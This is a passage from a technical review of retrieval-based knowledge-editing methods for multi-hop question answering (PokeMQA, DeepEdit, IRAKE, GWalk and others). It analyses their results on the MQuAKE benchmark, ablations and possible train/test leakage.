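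PokeMQA fails most often at the first hop. With one case active and the hint provided, it gets the first subquestion right in 67.8% of cases, averaged over the three lengths, and the whole chain right in 56.4%. If both figures use the any-of-three rule, it fails at the first hop in 32.2% of cases and at a later hop in 11.4%. With all 3,000 cases active, these failure rates rise to 38.0% and 22.3%. Most of the failures added by the larger memory therefore occur at later hops, but the first hop still accounts for more failures than all the others together.

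Some of those failures come from errors in the benchmark. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, found 672 cases among the 3,000 in which all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one question is "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?", but the chain is about the religion of Mohler's employer. A model whose subquestion is about Mohler's own religion has split the question sensibly but gets no credit.

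### What each part contributes

Gu and colleagues removed the disambiguator and the hint, separately and together, and kept the pre-detector in every test. The table shows hop-wise accuracy on the counterfactual subset.

| Parts included | GPT-3.5, one case active | GPT-3.5, all active | Llama-2-7B, all active | Vicuna-7B, all active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.0% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
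| Disambiguator only | 49.0% | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| Hint only | 56.1% | 33.8% | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Both | 56.4% | 39.8% | 23.9% | 25.3% |

With GPT-3.5 and all cases active, the disambiguator alone adds 4.3 points and the hint alone adds 3.9. Together they add 9.8, which is 1.6 more than the sum. The two could plausibly help each other, since a better subquestion is easier for the detector to match, but these are single runs and the difference is too small to establish that.

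The disambiguator makes almost no difference with one case active, because a memory of one to four edits rarely produces the two candidates it needs to run. It helps most on the full temporal set, where it raises GPT-3.5's score from 55.7% to 67.8% without the hint. This again suggests that it is useful mainly for telling similar edits apart.

How much the hint helps depends on the base model and the questions. With one case active, it adds 7.4 points for Vicuna-7B but only 1.3 for Llama-2-7B; on the temporal questions, it adds at most 1.1 points for any of the three models. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models already contain ample knowledge of the entities in these questions, and they recommend using the hint only where it justifies the extra computation.

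To test the original diagnosis further, Gu and colleagues replaced Contriever in MeLLo with their pre-detector and compared the result with PokeMQA without its disambiguator and hint. Both systems then search with the same model, but only MeLLo relies on the base model to judge contradictions. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo's hop-wise accuracy was 29.5% with one case active and 21.2% with all active. The reduced PokeMQA scored 49.0% and 29.9%.

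The PokeMQA paper concludes that separating the jobs is the key to the method's improvement. The evidence supports this, but the comparison is less clean than the paper suggests, because PokeMQA's prompt also makes the model state each intermediate answer on its own line, which hop-wise accuracy rewards. The new design seems to improve the intermediate steps more than the final answers. With one case active, the stripped-down PokeMQA scored 62.6% on final answers and the original MeLLo 57.4%, a much smaller gap than in hop-wise accuracy.

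In the same experiment, putting the pre-detector into MeLLo lowered MeLLo's hop-wise accuracy with all cases active from 25.3% to 21.2%, so the trained model was no better than Contriever at finding the closest edit. Its advantage within PokeMQA is that it can return no edit, whereas MeLLo's search always returns one.

### Does the detector work on edits it hasn't seen?

Zhong, Lu and colleagues object that PokeMQA trains its detector on data very similar to its test data. The training edits come from the 6,218 MQuAKE-CF cases outside the 3,000-case subset, and both sets of cases use the same 37 relations. They write that whether this inflates the scores "remains to be confirmed".

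This doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues' statement that no test edit appears in the training data. The training data omits the edit about WALL-E's creator, but it includes many other sentences made from the same "was created by" template, along with typical questions about creators. The detector may have learned 37 patterns rather than a general ability to match questions with facts.

The 3,000-case test subset comes from MQuAKE-CF, so training on the full dataset without first removing those cases would include test data in the training set. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) incorrectly states that the subset and MQuAKE-CF have no data points in common.

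Zhong, Lu and colleagues also worry that contradictory edits in the training data could teach the detector conflicting knowledge. This seems less serious, because the detector learns whether a sentence answers a question, not whether the sentence is true. Two edits that name different makers of the Ford Mustang both answer the question of who makes it, so they cause harm only when training uses one as a negative example for the other's question.

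Their experimental results are more troubling. They tested PokeMQA on a corrected set of 6,334 cases and reported separate scores for edited cases labelled "train" and "test". The table shows these scores with all the edits active, alongside those of MeLLo and their own method GWalk, which stores edits as a graph of triples.

| Method | Base model | Train cases | Test cases | Test ÷ train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
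| PokeMQA | Vicuna-7B | 30.8% | 3.3% | 0.11 |
| PokeMQA | Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 4.0% | 0.15 |
| MeLLo | Vicuna-7B | 7.7% | 4.6% | 0.59 |
| MeLLo | Mistral-7B | 24.9% | 13.3% | 0.53 |
| GWalk | Vicuna-7B | 62.1% | 44.6% | 0.72 |
| GWalk | Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 47.5% | 0.82 |

The paper labels the two groups but doesn't define them. The overall scores imply about 2,010 test cases and 4,260 train cases. The test cases may be the ones from the 3,000-case subset, which would fit these sizes and match PokeMQA's own division.

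MeLLo and GWalk also do worse on the test cases, though neither has components trained on MQuAKE, so those cases must be harder, perhaps because the 3,000-case subset has a larger share of long chains. But PokeMQA's score fell further than difficulty can explain. If it had fallen in the same proportion as MeLLo's, it would have been about 18% with Vicuna and 15% with Mistral, not 3% or 4%.

However, 3.3% is hard to reconcile with PokeMQA's earlier results. Gu and colleagues report a final-answer accuracy of 31.6% with Vicuna-7B on the 3,000-case subset with all edits active, having excluded those edits from training. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* later reported 36.8% for PokeMQA with Llama-3-8B on 2,002 cases from the same subset. Neither score would have been possible if the detector simply failed on unfamiliar edits, assuming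 the later test kept the original training split.

The contents of the memory could explain both sets of results. In Gu and colleagues' test, the memory contained only edits that the detector had not been trained on. In the test by Zhong, Lu and colleagues, it presumably contained a mixture, with edits from the training cases outnumbering the rest. If the detector gives higher scores to edits it was trained on, those edits could outrank the correct ones when a question concerns a fact outside the training cases. Neither paper tests this explanation, and an error in how the 2025 experiment ran PokeMQA could also be the cause.

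The distinction matters in practice because a builder who trains a detector on existing edits and later adds more will have this kind of mixed memory. None of these results shows how the detector handles a relation outside the 37. Training it on 30 relations and testing it on the other seven would test this directly.

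## Choosing each reasoning step with DeepEdit

PokeMQA uses a trained classifier instead of the base model to decide whether an edit applies. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves that decision to the base model but breaks it into several narrow questions, each with its own prompt. The system has no specially trained parts and asks no subquestions. The base model reasons one sentence at a time, and the program either keeps each sentence or replaces it with a stored edit.

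### Sentences as candidates

The idea comes from constrained decoding, a family of techniques for steering a model as it generates text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and constrained decoding usually adjusts these probabilities, for example to control the tone. This requires access to the probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. DeepEdit doesn't need them because it chooses between whole sentences.

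In each round, the base model writes one reasoning step $g$, such as "George Orwell died in the city of London". The program turns it into a vector with BERT, an older language model, and retrieves the $N$ stored edits with the closest vectors. The candidates for the next step are then

$$C = \{g,\ e_1,\ e_2,\ \dots,\ e_N\}$$

DeepEdit compares the stored statements with a reasoning step that is also a statement, rather than with a question as MeLLo does. Even a false step therefore makes a good search query. For example, "George Orwell died in the city of London" differs by only one word from the edit that corrects it.

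### Four constraints

A candidate has to meet four constraints. The base model checks them itself, using handwritten prompts.

| Constraint | What it requires | How DeepEdit checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | The step differs from the earlier steps | A prompt asks whether it means the same as the previous step |
| Coherence | The step is relevant to the previous one | A prompt asks whether the two are related |
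| Receptiveness | The step contradicts no stored edit | The program retrieves the closest edits, and a prompt asks whether they contradict the step |
| Pertinence | The step helps to answer the question | See below |

DeepEdit simplifies two of these checks. For conciseness, it compares each step only with the previous one rather than with every earlier one, because Wang, Chen and colleagues observe that repeats are usually consecutive. A model that alternated between two sentences would pass this check. For receptiveness, it compares each step only with the closest edits, which is safer because a sentence that contradicts an edit is nearly always about the same thing.

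How DeepEdit checks pertinence is less clear. The project page for *DeepEdit* describes a check on the whole chain of reasoning, which fails if the chain doesn't reach an answer. The paper sets the default limit at five steps because unhelpful steps tend to delay the answer. But it also reports how accurately the model judges pertinence on pairs of sentences. This implies a prompted check on individual steps, which a builder could combine with the check on the whole chain.

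### Which valid candidate goes first

Several candidates can pass the checks, which only accept or reject candidates and don't rank them. DeepEdit puts valid edits ahead of the model's own step, presumably because if an edit fits the chain at this point, the question probably needs it, while the model's own step may be out of date.

The program then follows the first candidate and keeps the others on a stack, a list from which it takes the most recently added item first. This is depth-first search. It stops as soon as one chain reaches an answer, without exploring the rest. One reading of the full procedure is:

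```
stack = [empty chain]
while stack is not empty:
    chain = take the top chain from stack
    if chain states an answer:
        return it
    if chain has reached the step limit:
        go back to the start of the loop
    own_step   = model writes the next step of chain
    edits      = N stored edits closest to own_step
    valid      = those of own_step and edits that pass the checks
    put chain + own_step on stack, if own_step is valid
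    put chain + each valid edit on top of it
return no answer
```

Breadth-first search would instead extend every valid chain by one step before going any deeper. If $c$ candidates survive at each step and the question has $h$ hops, the work grows as $O(c^h)$. Depth-first search needs only $O(h)$ steps if it never has to backtrack. With three survivors per step and four hops, it would then take 4 steps, compared with 120 for breadth-first search.

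The measured difference is smaller. On the three- and four-hop questions in the 3,000-case subset, with Llama-2-7B, Wang, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 11.5 steps per question for breadth-first search and 3.9 for depth-first search. If breadth-first search explored every branch to the end, 11.5 steps would correspond to about 1.6 valid candidates per step. So the ranking rule usually orders at most two or three sentences.

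The paper is vague about what happens when a chain fails. According to one passage, reasoning terminates if it doesn't find an answer within the limit. According to a figure caption, the program goes back to the stack and tries another chain. Both can be true if "terminates" refers to a single chain, but it is unclear whether the limit applies to each chain or to the whole search. The difference matters for long questions. The examples in DeepEdit's prompt end with a separate line such as "Asia is the answer", so a four-hop question takes five steps if that line counts. A limit of five steps for the whole search would then leave no room to try another chain. The code repository for *DeepEdit* includes a notebook that runs the method on GPT-3.5, which is the best starting point for reimplementing it.

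Much of the appeal of a search is that it can backtrack. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call systems that only move forwards brittle, because a minor retrieval error can derail them. But DeepEdit can backtrack only when a chain fails to produce an answer, so a chain that reaches a wrong answer still ends the search. The average of 3.9 steps also suggests that backtracking is rare, since these questions average 3.5 hops and some need an extra line for the answer.

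### Moving Orwell's death to Bucharest

The paper's main example is the question "The writer of the novel '1984' died in which continent?" One edit moves George Orwell's death from London to Bucharest, and another moves Bucharest from Europe to North America. The correct answer is therefore North America.

| Hop | What an unedited model would write | Stored edit | Next step in the correct chain |
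|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writer of "1984" is George Orwell | None | The model's own step |
| 2 | George Orwell died in London | George Orwell died in Bucharest | The edit |
| 3 | Bucharest is in Europe | Bucharest is in North America | The edit |

At the second hop, the model's own step fails the receptiveness check because it contradicts the edit about Orwell's death. The edit passes and becomes the next line of reasoning. The model continues from "Bucharest" as if it had written that line itself, and its next step retrieves the second edit in the same way. It then states the answer.

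MeLLo gets this question wrong. According to Wang, Chen and colleagues, it fails to write the subquestion that would lead to the final answer. The missing subquestion is presumably about Bucharest's continent, because DeepEdit finds the edit placing Bucharest in North America and MeLLo doesn't. The question's wording may be part of the reason, since it asks for a continent and never mentions a city. A model could easily ask "In which continent did George Orwell die?" and skip a hop.

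DeepEdit should handle this mistake better. If the model wrote "George Orwell died in Europe", the closest edit would probably still be the one about his death in Bucharest. DeepEdit could then add that edit to the chain as the next step, restoring the missing city. In MeLLo, the model would have to identify on its own that dying in Bucharest is relevant to a question about continents, and then generate a further question.

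Unlike in the WALL-E case, though, the wrong answer here doesn't show which edit the system missed. A system that misses the first edit answers Europe because London is in Europe, and one that misses only the second answers Europe because Bucharest is.

### How good are the checks?

DeepEdit depends on the base model's ability to apply the constraints. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this ability on 4,000 pairs of sentences from MQuAKE that satisfied the constraints and 4,000 pairs that combined sentences from different cases, so guessing would score 50%.

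| Base model | Conciseness | Coherence | Receptiveness | Pertinence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.3% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 86.7% |

Llama-2-7B is right roughly 80% of the time, and GPT-3.5 over 90% except on pertinence. These figures probably overstate how accurate both models are in use, because the test pairs sentences from unrelated cases, which are easy to recognise as unrelated. In use, the candidates are the edits that most resemble the model's own step. The test also makes little sense for receptiveness and conciseness. The paper describes the unrelated pairs as negative examples, but sentences from different cases rarely contradict or repeat each other, so most pairs should satisfy both constraints.

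The paper also removes one constraint at a time, with 100 cases active. All the constraints together score 49.1%.

| Constraint removed | Accuracy | Loss from 49.1% | Loss from 47.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 42.9% | 6.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Receptiveness | 45.2% | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Conciseness | 46.1% | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Pertinence | 46.6% | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |

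The last column is there because the starting score of 49.1% is doubtful. The paper labels this experiment as GPT-3.5, but its main results give GPT-3.5 a score of 47.2% in what looks like the same setting. There, 49.1% is the score of text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. The experiment may have used that model and been mislabeled, or only the starting score may have been copied from the wrong row. In the second case, the constraints matter less than they seem to, and the loss from removing pertinence is small enough to be noise. Coherence is the most important constraint either way.

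Receptiveness matters surprisingly little, given that it is the constraint that stops the model from contradicting an edit. The ranking rule probably explains this. Without the receptiveness check, "George Orwell died in London" becomes a valid candidate, but the edit about Bucharest is also valid and ranks higher. The outdated step is chosen only when the right edit is missing or fails another check. The ranking rule offers no such protection when the coherence check is removed. Irrelevant edits then have one less check to pass, and any that pass rank above a correct step generated by the model.

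### Why the hard set isn't harder

More than two thirds of the cases in the 3,000-case subset have at most two edits. Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they built MQuAKE-hard from 429 four-hop cases outside the subset, each with four edits, one per hop. They also made a cleaner version of the subset by removing 998 cases where edits from other cases made the marked answer wrong, which left 2,002. The table shows accuracy with 100 cases active.

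| Base model | Method | Ordinary set (3,000) | Clean set (2,002) | Hard set (429) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MeLLo | 16.3% | 17.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | DeepEdit | 27.6% | 29.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 29.9% | 31.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepEdit | 47.2% | 60.1% | 51.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | MeLLo | 32.2% | 33.5% | 4.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | DeepEdit | 49.1% | 60.9% | 52.0% |

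Every question in the hard set has four hops, and MeLLo scores much lower on it than on the ordinary set, as expected. But DeepEdit with GPT-3.5 scores higher on the hard set (51.3%) than on the ordinary set (47.2%). DeepEdit with text-davinci-003 also does better on the hard set.

Bad cases in the ordinary set are part of the answer. On the clean set, DeepEdit with GPT-3.5 scores 60.1%, so the hard set is harder after all. The gap is still small, given that the clean set averages only 2.7 hops. If every hop had the same chance of success, DeepEdit's scores would imply about 83% per hop on the clean set and 85% on the hard set. The same rough calculation for MeLLo gives 65% and 44%.

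A likely explanation is that the hard set suits a rule that favours edits, because every hop there has one. Preferring an edit to the model's own step is therefore right at every hop, and the only risk is picking the wrong edit. In the ordinary set, every hop has an edit in only 1,065 of the 3,000 cases, and about a third of all hops have none, according to the case counts in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024). At the hops without an edit, the model's own step is the right one, and any edit that wrongly passes the checks replaces it. This explanation is an inference from DeepEdit's design and scores, and the DeepEdit paper doesn't test it.

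The 998 removed cases offer some support for this. The published averages imply that they have about 3.6 hops and 1.6 edits each, so more than half of their hops are unedited. If the scores on the clean set come from the same runs, DeepEdit with GPT-3.5 answered about 21% of the removed cases correctly, compared with 60% of the others, while MeLLo answered about 27%, compared with 31% of the others. DeepEdit therefore seems to have done worse than MeLLo, the system it was meant to improve on, on the cases with the most unedited hops. Spoiled answers account for some of this, but most of the edits that spoil them should be absent when only 100 cases are active.

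Another experiment in the paper suggests, by contrast, that DeepEdit doesn't often let irrelevant edits into the chain. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the original questions and filled the memory only with edits from other cases. It scored 55.7% without any editing system and 55.5% with DeepEdit. If irrelevant edits often got in, the score should have fallen further. However, the researchers assume that edits from other cases don't change the answers, which can't be right for the 998 cases where they found that such edits do. With the full memory active, a system that applied every relevant edit would have lost a good deal of accuracy on this test. The very small drop therefore suggests that the memory was small, and irrelevant edits would be less of a problem in a small memory anyway.

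Favouring edits helps only if the model can tell which edit belongs at each hop. Llama-2-7B misjudges coherence more than a fifth of the time even on easy pairs, and it scores 14.5% on the hard set, about half its score on the ordinary one.

Later researchers have rerun DeepEdit as a baseline, including in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, but an overall score isn't enough to answer this question. It would help to hold the number of hops fixed and report accuracy separately for cases with zero, one, two and three unedited hops. If the ranking rule is responsible, DeepEdit's lead over MeLLo should shrink as the number of unedited hops increases.

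## Making subquestions match the stored edits

Most edit-memory systems search their memory with subquestions, though DeepEdit uses statements. The search can succeed only if the subquestion is about a fact in the memory, but the model writes its subquestions without seeing the memory. It may write a sensible subquestion that no stored edit answers, then answer it from its weights with an outdated fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*.

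### Subquestions that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose the memory contains an edit naming a new president of the United States, and someone asks "Where was the current First Lady of the United States of America born?" A model may well start with the subquestion "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" This is coarser than the stored edit because it combines two hops, identifying the president and then the president's wife, and the edit applies to the first, which the model skipped. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model names the previous president's wife.

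A subquestion can also be more specific than the stored edit it needs to match. In a case study by Liu and colleagues, PokeMQA's first subquestion asks for a country, and the retrieved edit gives Los Angeles as the answer. The next hop needs another stored edit, which puts Los Angeles in Asia. But the model generates the subquestion "Which state is Los Angeles located in?" Because the edit gives a continent rather than a state, PokeMQA skips it and gets the final answer wrong.

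In both cases, the mistake happened when the model split the question, so a better scope detector wouldn't fix it. "First Lady" is a different relation from "president", and "state" from "continent", so both edits are out of scope and a detector should reject them.

The coarse kind of mismatch seems more serious in practice. A new president usually means a new First Lady, so a system that skips the edit gives an answer that is wrong in the real world. The Los Angeles case owes more to the benchmark's invented edits. The edit in that case changes the continent of Los Angeles but not of California, so the answer depends on the route. A model that goes through California reaches North America using only unedited facts. A real change would rarely create such a contradiction.

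### Searching before splitting

Liu and colleagues' system, IRAKE, reverses the usual order. It searches the memory before the model writes each subquestion, so that the model can word the subquestion to fit an edit that is actually there. The memory stores every edit together with the one-hop question that it answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The program compares the whole question with every stored edit, using PokeMQA's trained encoder, and keeps the three closest.
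2. The model picks the edit that would help most with the next step of the split, or none.
3. The model writes the next subquestion, with the chosen edit's question as a reference.
4. The program searches again with the new subquestion, using PokeMQA's detector. If it finds an edit, the edit supplies the answer. Otherwise the model answers from its weights.
5. The model rewrites the original question to include that answer, and the next round begins.

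For the First Lady question, the first search should ideally find the edit about the president. That edit's question, "Who is the president of the USA?", would then prompt the model to ask about the president before asking about the president's wife.

The rewriting in step 5 lets the first search find edits to later hops. In the WALL-E case, after two rounds the rewritten question would be something like "In which city is the headquarters of the University of Glasgow located?", which makes the edit about the university easy to find.

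In step 3, the model is given the edit's question but not the edit itself, because an invented edit that contradicts the model's training can distract it. Given the edit "The capital of the United Kingdom is Angri", for example, a model might write "Is Angri the correct capital of the United Kingdom?" as its next subquestion, which doesn't help answer the original question. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with all edits active, accuracy was 42.1% without guidance, 50.2% when the model was given the edited fact, and 55.2% when it was given the question.

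Stronger models may be more likely to produce this kind of doubt. GPT-4o-mini selected 62.6% of the edits it needed in step 2, compared with 55.8% for Llama-3-8B. But its output expressed doubt more often (335 times, compared with 279 for Llama), and its final accuracy was only 46.8%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite came between the other two on all three measures. Three models are too few to establish a cause, but anyone moving to a newer model has reason to check for subquestions that cast doubt on the stored edits.

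### Borrowing a solution, and going back

IRAKE also keeps a library of solved questions. Before it starts on a new question, it looks for a solved one with a similarity of at least 0.80 and adds that question's full split into subquestions to the prompt. The idea is that questions of the same shape usually split the same way. For example, a question about the capital of the country where someone's spouse is a citizen needs the same three hops whoever the person is.

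Guidance from an edit can also mislead the model. One question asks for the political leader of the country of origin of *Danse Macabre*, and the relevant edit is "Danse Macabre was created in France". The first search may instead retrieve an edit about who wrote *Danse Russe*. The question behind that edit could lead the model to generate the subquestion "Who wrote Danse Macabre?" and skip the relevant edit.

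To recover from such mistakes, IRAKE saves an unguided version of its current state whenever it uses guidance:

```
saved = empty stack
at each guided step:
    put the unguided state on saved
    if the new subquestion retrieves an edit:
        empty saved
when the model reaches a final answer:
    if saved is empty:
        return the answer
    otherwise:
        take the top state from saved and continue without guidance
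```

If a state remains on the stack at the end, the program has found no edit since it last emptied the stack. IRAKE treats this as a sign that it missed an edit, but many correct chains end with an unedited hop. In the Kushner example, no edit concerns the capital of Canada, yet IRAKE's prompt demonstrates guidance at that hop, with "What is the capital city of USA?" as the reference question. A run that followed this example would find Ottawa and then go back because of the saved state, although the answer was already right. The second attempt takes extra time and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

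### What each part of IRAKE contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the three parts one at a time. The table shows multi-hop accuracy with Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE-2002, the clean set from the DeepEdit paper.

| Version | One case active | 100 active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRAKE | 65.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| No guidance from edits | 43.4% | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| No similar solved case | 61.5% | 55.5% | 51.6% |
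| No backtracking | 64.5% | 57.2% | 54.1% |

Guidance from edits matters most. With one case active, removing it lowers the score by 21.9 points, compared with 3.8 for removing the solved case and 0.8 for removing backtracking.

However, the guidance would help a real system by less than 21.9 points. With one case active, the memory holds only the edits that the question needs, and IRAKE keeps the three closest. Only 268 of the 2,002 cases have more than three edits. In the rest, the first search always returns every relevant edit and nothing else, so the model effectively receives a list of the edited hops. The 43.4% also looks too low, because the same version scored 48.5% with 100 cases active, when the task should be harder. The losses in the other two columns, 10.0 and 13.1 points, are better estimates of how much the guidance would help in practice.

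With a full memory, the first search is much less reliable. The three closest edits included only 58.2% of the edits the questions needed. Keeping five raised this to 67.5% but also gave the model more irrelevant edits to choose from, and the share of correct choices in step 2 fell from 83.3% to 75.9%. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 55.2% to 54.0%.

Liu and colleagues also measured edit skipping more directly, by counting how many of the necessary edits the system retrieved. On the 411 four-hop questions in MQuAKE-2002, guidance raised this share from 47.6% to 56.7%, and accuracy rose from 33.1% to 43.8%. IRAKE therefore reduces edit skipping, but it still missed more than two in five of the necessary edits on these questions. It also takes nearly three times as long per question as PokeMQA.

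### Does the library contain test cases?

Liu and colleagues write that they sampled the 500 solved cases at random from a "training set" of 9,218. The full MQuAKE-CF dataset is the same size, and it includes the 3,000-case subset and therefore all 2,002 test cases. The paper doesn't mention removing the test cases. If they stayed in, the library would contain about 109 of them, and about 23 of the 429 cases in the hard set. When IRAKE tried to answer one of these questions, the closest solved case would be the same question with its correct split.

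Leakage could explain most of the 3.7 points that the library adds with all edits active, but not all of them. The library would contain about 5.4% of the test cases, and IRAKE gets 51.6% right without any library, so answering every leaked case correctly would raise overall accuracy by only about 2.6 points.

Results with a smaller library suggest that the solved cases do help. A library of 100 cases, instead of 500, raised accuracy by 2.3 points over having no library, and leakage could account for at most about half a point of that gain. Choosing a similar case also worked better than choosing a random one, which added only 1.0 point over no library. The larger benefit comes from guidance by edits, which doesn't depend on the library.

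Removing the 3,000-case subset and the hard set before sampling would avoid the problem and still leave at least 5,789 cases, far more than the library needs.

### Looking up edits in a graph

IRAKE still compares sentences, so it can retrieve an edit that merely looks similar. Other systems store the edits as a graph, in which entities are points and relations are labelled links between them. The edit about WALL-E's creator becomes a link labelled "creator" from WALL-E to James Watt. To update a fact, the program only has to point the link to a different entity.

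GWalk, the method that Zhong, Lu and colleagues built alongside their corrected version of MQuAKE, is a simple example. The model first identifies the starting entity and lists the relations in the order that the question needs them. It doesn't have to know the entities in the middle yet. The program then follows the list one hop at a time:

```
subject   = starting entity in the question
relations = model lists the relations in order

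for relation in relations:
    node = stored subject most similar to subject, if similar enough
    link = link from node most similar to relation, if similar enough
    if node and link both exist:
        answer = entity at the end of link
    else:
        subquestion = model turns subject and relation into a question
        answer = model answers subquestion
    subject = answer

return answer
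```

The published algorithm queries the model for an answer at every hop and overwrites that answer if the graph contains an edit. The version above checks the graph first, which gives the same result with fewer calls to the model.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues use the question "What is the official language of the country where Karl Alvarez holds citizenship?" The starting entity is Alvarez, and the relations are "citizenship" and "official language". Suppose the memory contains an edit making Alvarez a citizen of Norway, but no edit about Norway itself.

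| Hop | Subject | Relation | Result of the lookup | Answer carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karl Alvarez | Citizenship | Norway | Norway, from the edit |
| 2 | Norway | Official language | Nothing | Norwegian, from the model |

As in PokeMQA, the program supplies the edited answer directly, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the edit contradicts what it knows.

### Why a graph retrieves fewer irrelevant edits

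A sentence search combines the subject and the relation into a single similarity score, so an edit with the right relation but the wrong subject can score highly, especially when templates make the sentences look alike. If the 2,786 edits in Gu and colleagues' memory were spread evenly over MQuAKE's 37 relations, each relation would have about 75 edits. A subquestion about one company's chief executive would then resemble dozens of stored sentences about other companies' chief executives.

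In an example from Zhong, Lu and colleagues, the question is which country Twitter's CEO is a citizen of, and an edit makes Parag Agrawal the CEO. MeLLo instead retrieves "The chief executive officer of CBS Corporation is Steve Jobs", keeps its own answer, Elon Musk, and continues from there. GWalk first looks for Twitter among the stored subjects, which rules out the CBS edit before GWalk considers the relation.

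The same test helps when no edit applies. With MeLLo, the model correctly answers that the film *Premam* originated in India. The search then returns an unrelated edit, that Carnatic music was created in Poland, and the model's next subquestion is about the capital of Poland. GWalk finds no entry for *Premam* in the graph, so it keeps the answer India.

GWalk matches names and relations approximately, by comparing their vectors and accepting a match above a threshold, so it can connect "USA" with "United States". It can confuse two people with similar names if the threshold is too low, or miss an edit stored under another name if the threshold is too high. The advantage is that the subject and relation must each pass, so a very close match on one can't make up for a poor match on the other.

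The lookup doesn't eliminate edit skipping, however. If the model lists "First Lady" and "place of birth" as the relations, the program may find the United States in the graph but no "First Lady" link. It then queries the model, which gives the outdated answer. To prevent this, the model has to plan the question using relations that the graph contains.

### Four variations

*LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes GMeLLo, which makes the model choose relations from a fixed list of 50. For a question about the capital of the country where the child of Eeyore's creator is a citizen, the chain is creator, child, country of citizenship, capital. GMeLLo turns the chain into a formal query and runs it on Wikidata, with the edits replacing the old facts. If the query returns nothing, the model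 answers using the most similar edit sentences. With all 3,000 counterfactual cases active, GMeLLo scored 49.0% to MeLLo's 9.8% on GPT-J, and 41.9% to PokeMQA's 31.6% on Vicuna-7B. The fixed list should reduce mismatches between the chain and the graph, but GPT-3.5 helped choose the 50 relations from the test questions, and the list would be harder to draw up without knowing the questions in advance.

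*Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Lu, Zhou and colleagues, adds trained parts to a graph that holds only edits. The system, KEDKG, extracts triples from ordinary sentences and links different names for the same entity. A new edit replaces any older one with the same subject and relation. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B writes all the subquestions at once, with a placeholder for each unknown entity, and two small classifiers then identify the subject and the relation. With Llama-2-7B as the base model and all 3,000 cases active, KEDKG reached 43.9% hop-wise accuracy, compared with 23.9% for PokeMQA. Replacing the relation classifier with a general similarity model cut multi-hop accuracy from 48.3% to 16.8%, which shows how much a graph lookup depends on recognising different wordings of a relation.

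KEDKG's lead over PokeMQA isn't trustworthy, because its training data appears to include the test cases. Lu and colleagues state that they trained on the 9,218 cases of MQuAKE-CF and tested on the 3,000-case subset, with no overlap. But a footnote by Chen and colleagues confirms that the subset is part of MQuAKE-CF. Unless Lu and colleagues give the wrong number of training cases, KEDKG learned to split the same questions it was tested on. This is a much bigger problem than the possible overlap in IRAKE's library, which could contain only about one in 18 test cases.

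CHECK, the system in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, verifies the split before using it. It borrows the idea of type checking from programming, where a compiler rejects a function that receives the wrong kind of input. Each relation takes a person, place or thing and returns a person, place or thing, according to a list that the researchers labelled by hand. CHECK counts the places where one relation's output doesn't fit the next relation's input:

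$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{output type of } r_i \ne \text{input type of } r_{i+1}\big]$$

For WALL-E, the correct chain runs from a thing to a person (creator), to a thing (employer), to a place (headquarters), so $A = 0$. If the model had listed employer first and creator second, the creator relation would return a person where the headquarters relation takes a thing. CHECK would then try other orders and choose the valid one that moved the fewest relations. If no order worked, it would prompt the model for a new chain, raising the temperature by 0.1 each time to make the output more random. Averaged over three base models and four versions of MQuAKE, CHECK scored 22.8 points higher than the next-best system. On the 3,000-case subset with Vicuna-7B, it scored 47.6% and PokeMQA 31.0%. Neither of the paper's two core experiments removes the type check, so they don't measure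 how much of the lead comes from it. The check also can't detect either kind of edit skipping. The First Lady chain passes because a First Lady is a person and a person has a place of birth. A chain from a city to a state to a continent also passes.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *ALEX*, leave the split alone and replace the search in MeLLo, PokeMQA or DeepEdit. ALEX sorts the edits into clusters and has a language model write several questions that each edit could answer. For each subquestion, the program selects up to three clusters, then scores every edit $e$ in them:

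$$\Psi(e) = 0.5\,\cos(q, e) + 0.5\,\max_{h \in H(e)} \cos(q, h)$$

Here $q$ is the subquestion, $H(e)$ is the set of questions written for the edit, and $\cos$ measures the similarity of their vectors. With 12 clusters, the method reduced the average number of edits to compare from 2,764 to 368 on the newer 3,000-case subset. On the original subset, with a DeepSeek base model, it raised PokeMQA's accuracy from 41.9% to 51.3%. The extra questions should help more when a subquestion and an edit differ in wording than when they differ in granularity. For example, even if "Who is the First Lady?" retrieved the edit about the president, the edit would supply the wrong person.

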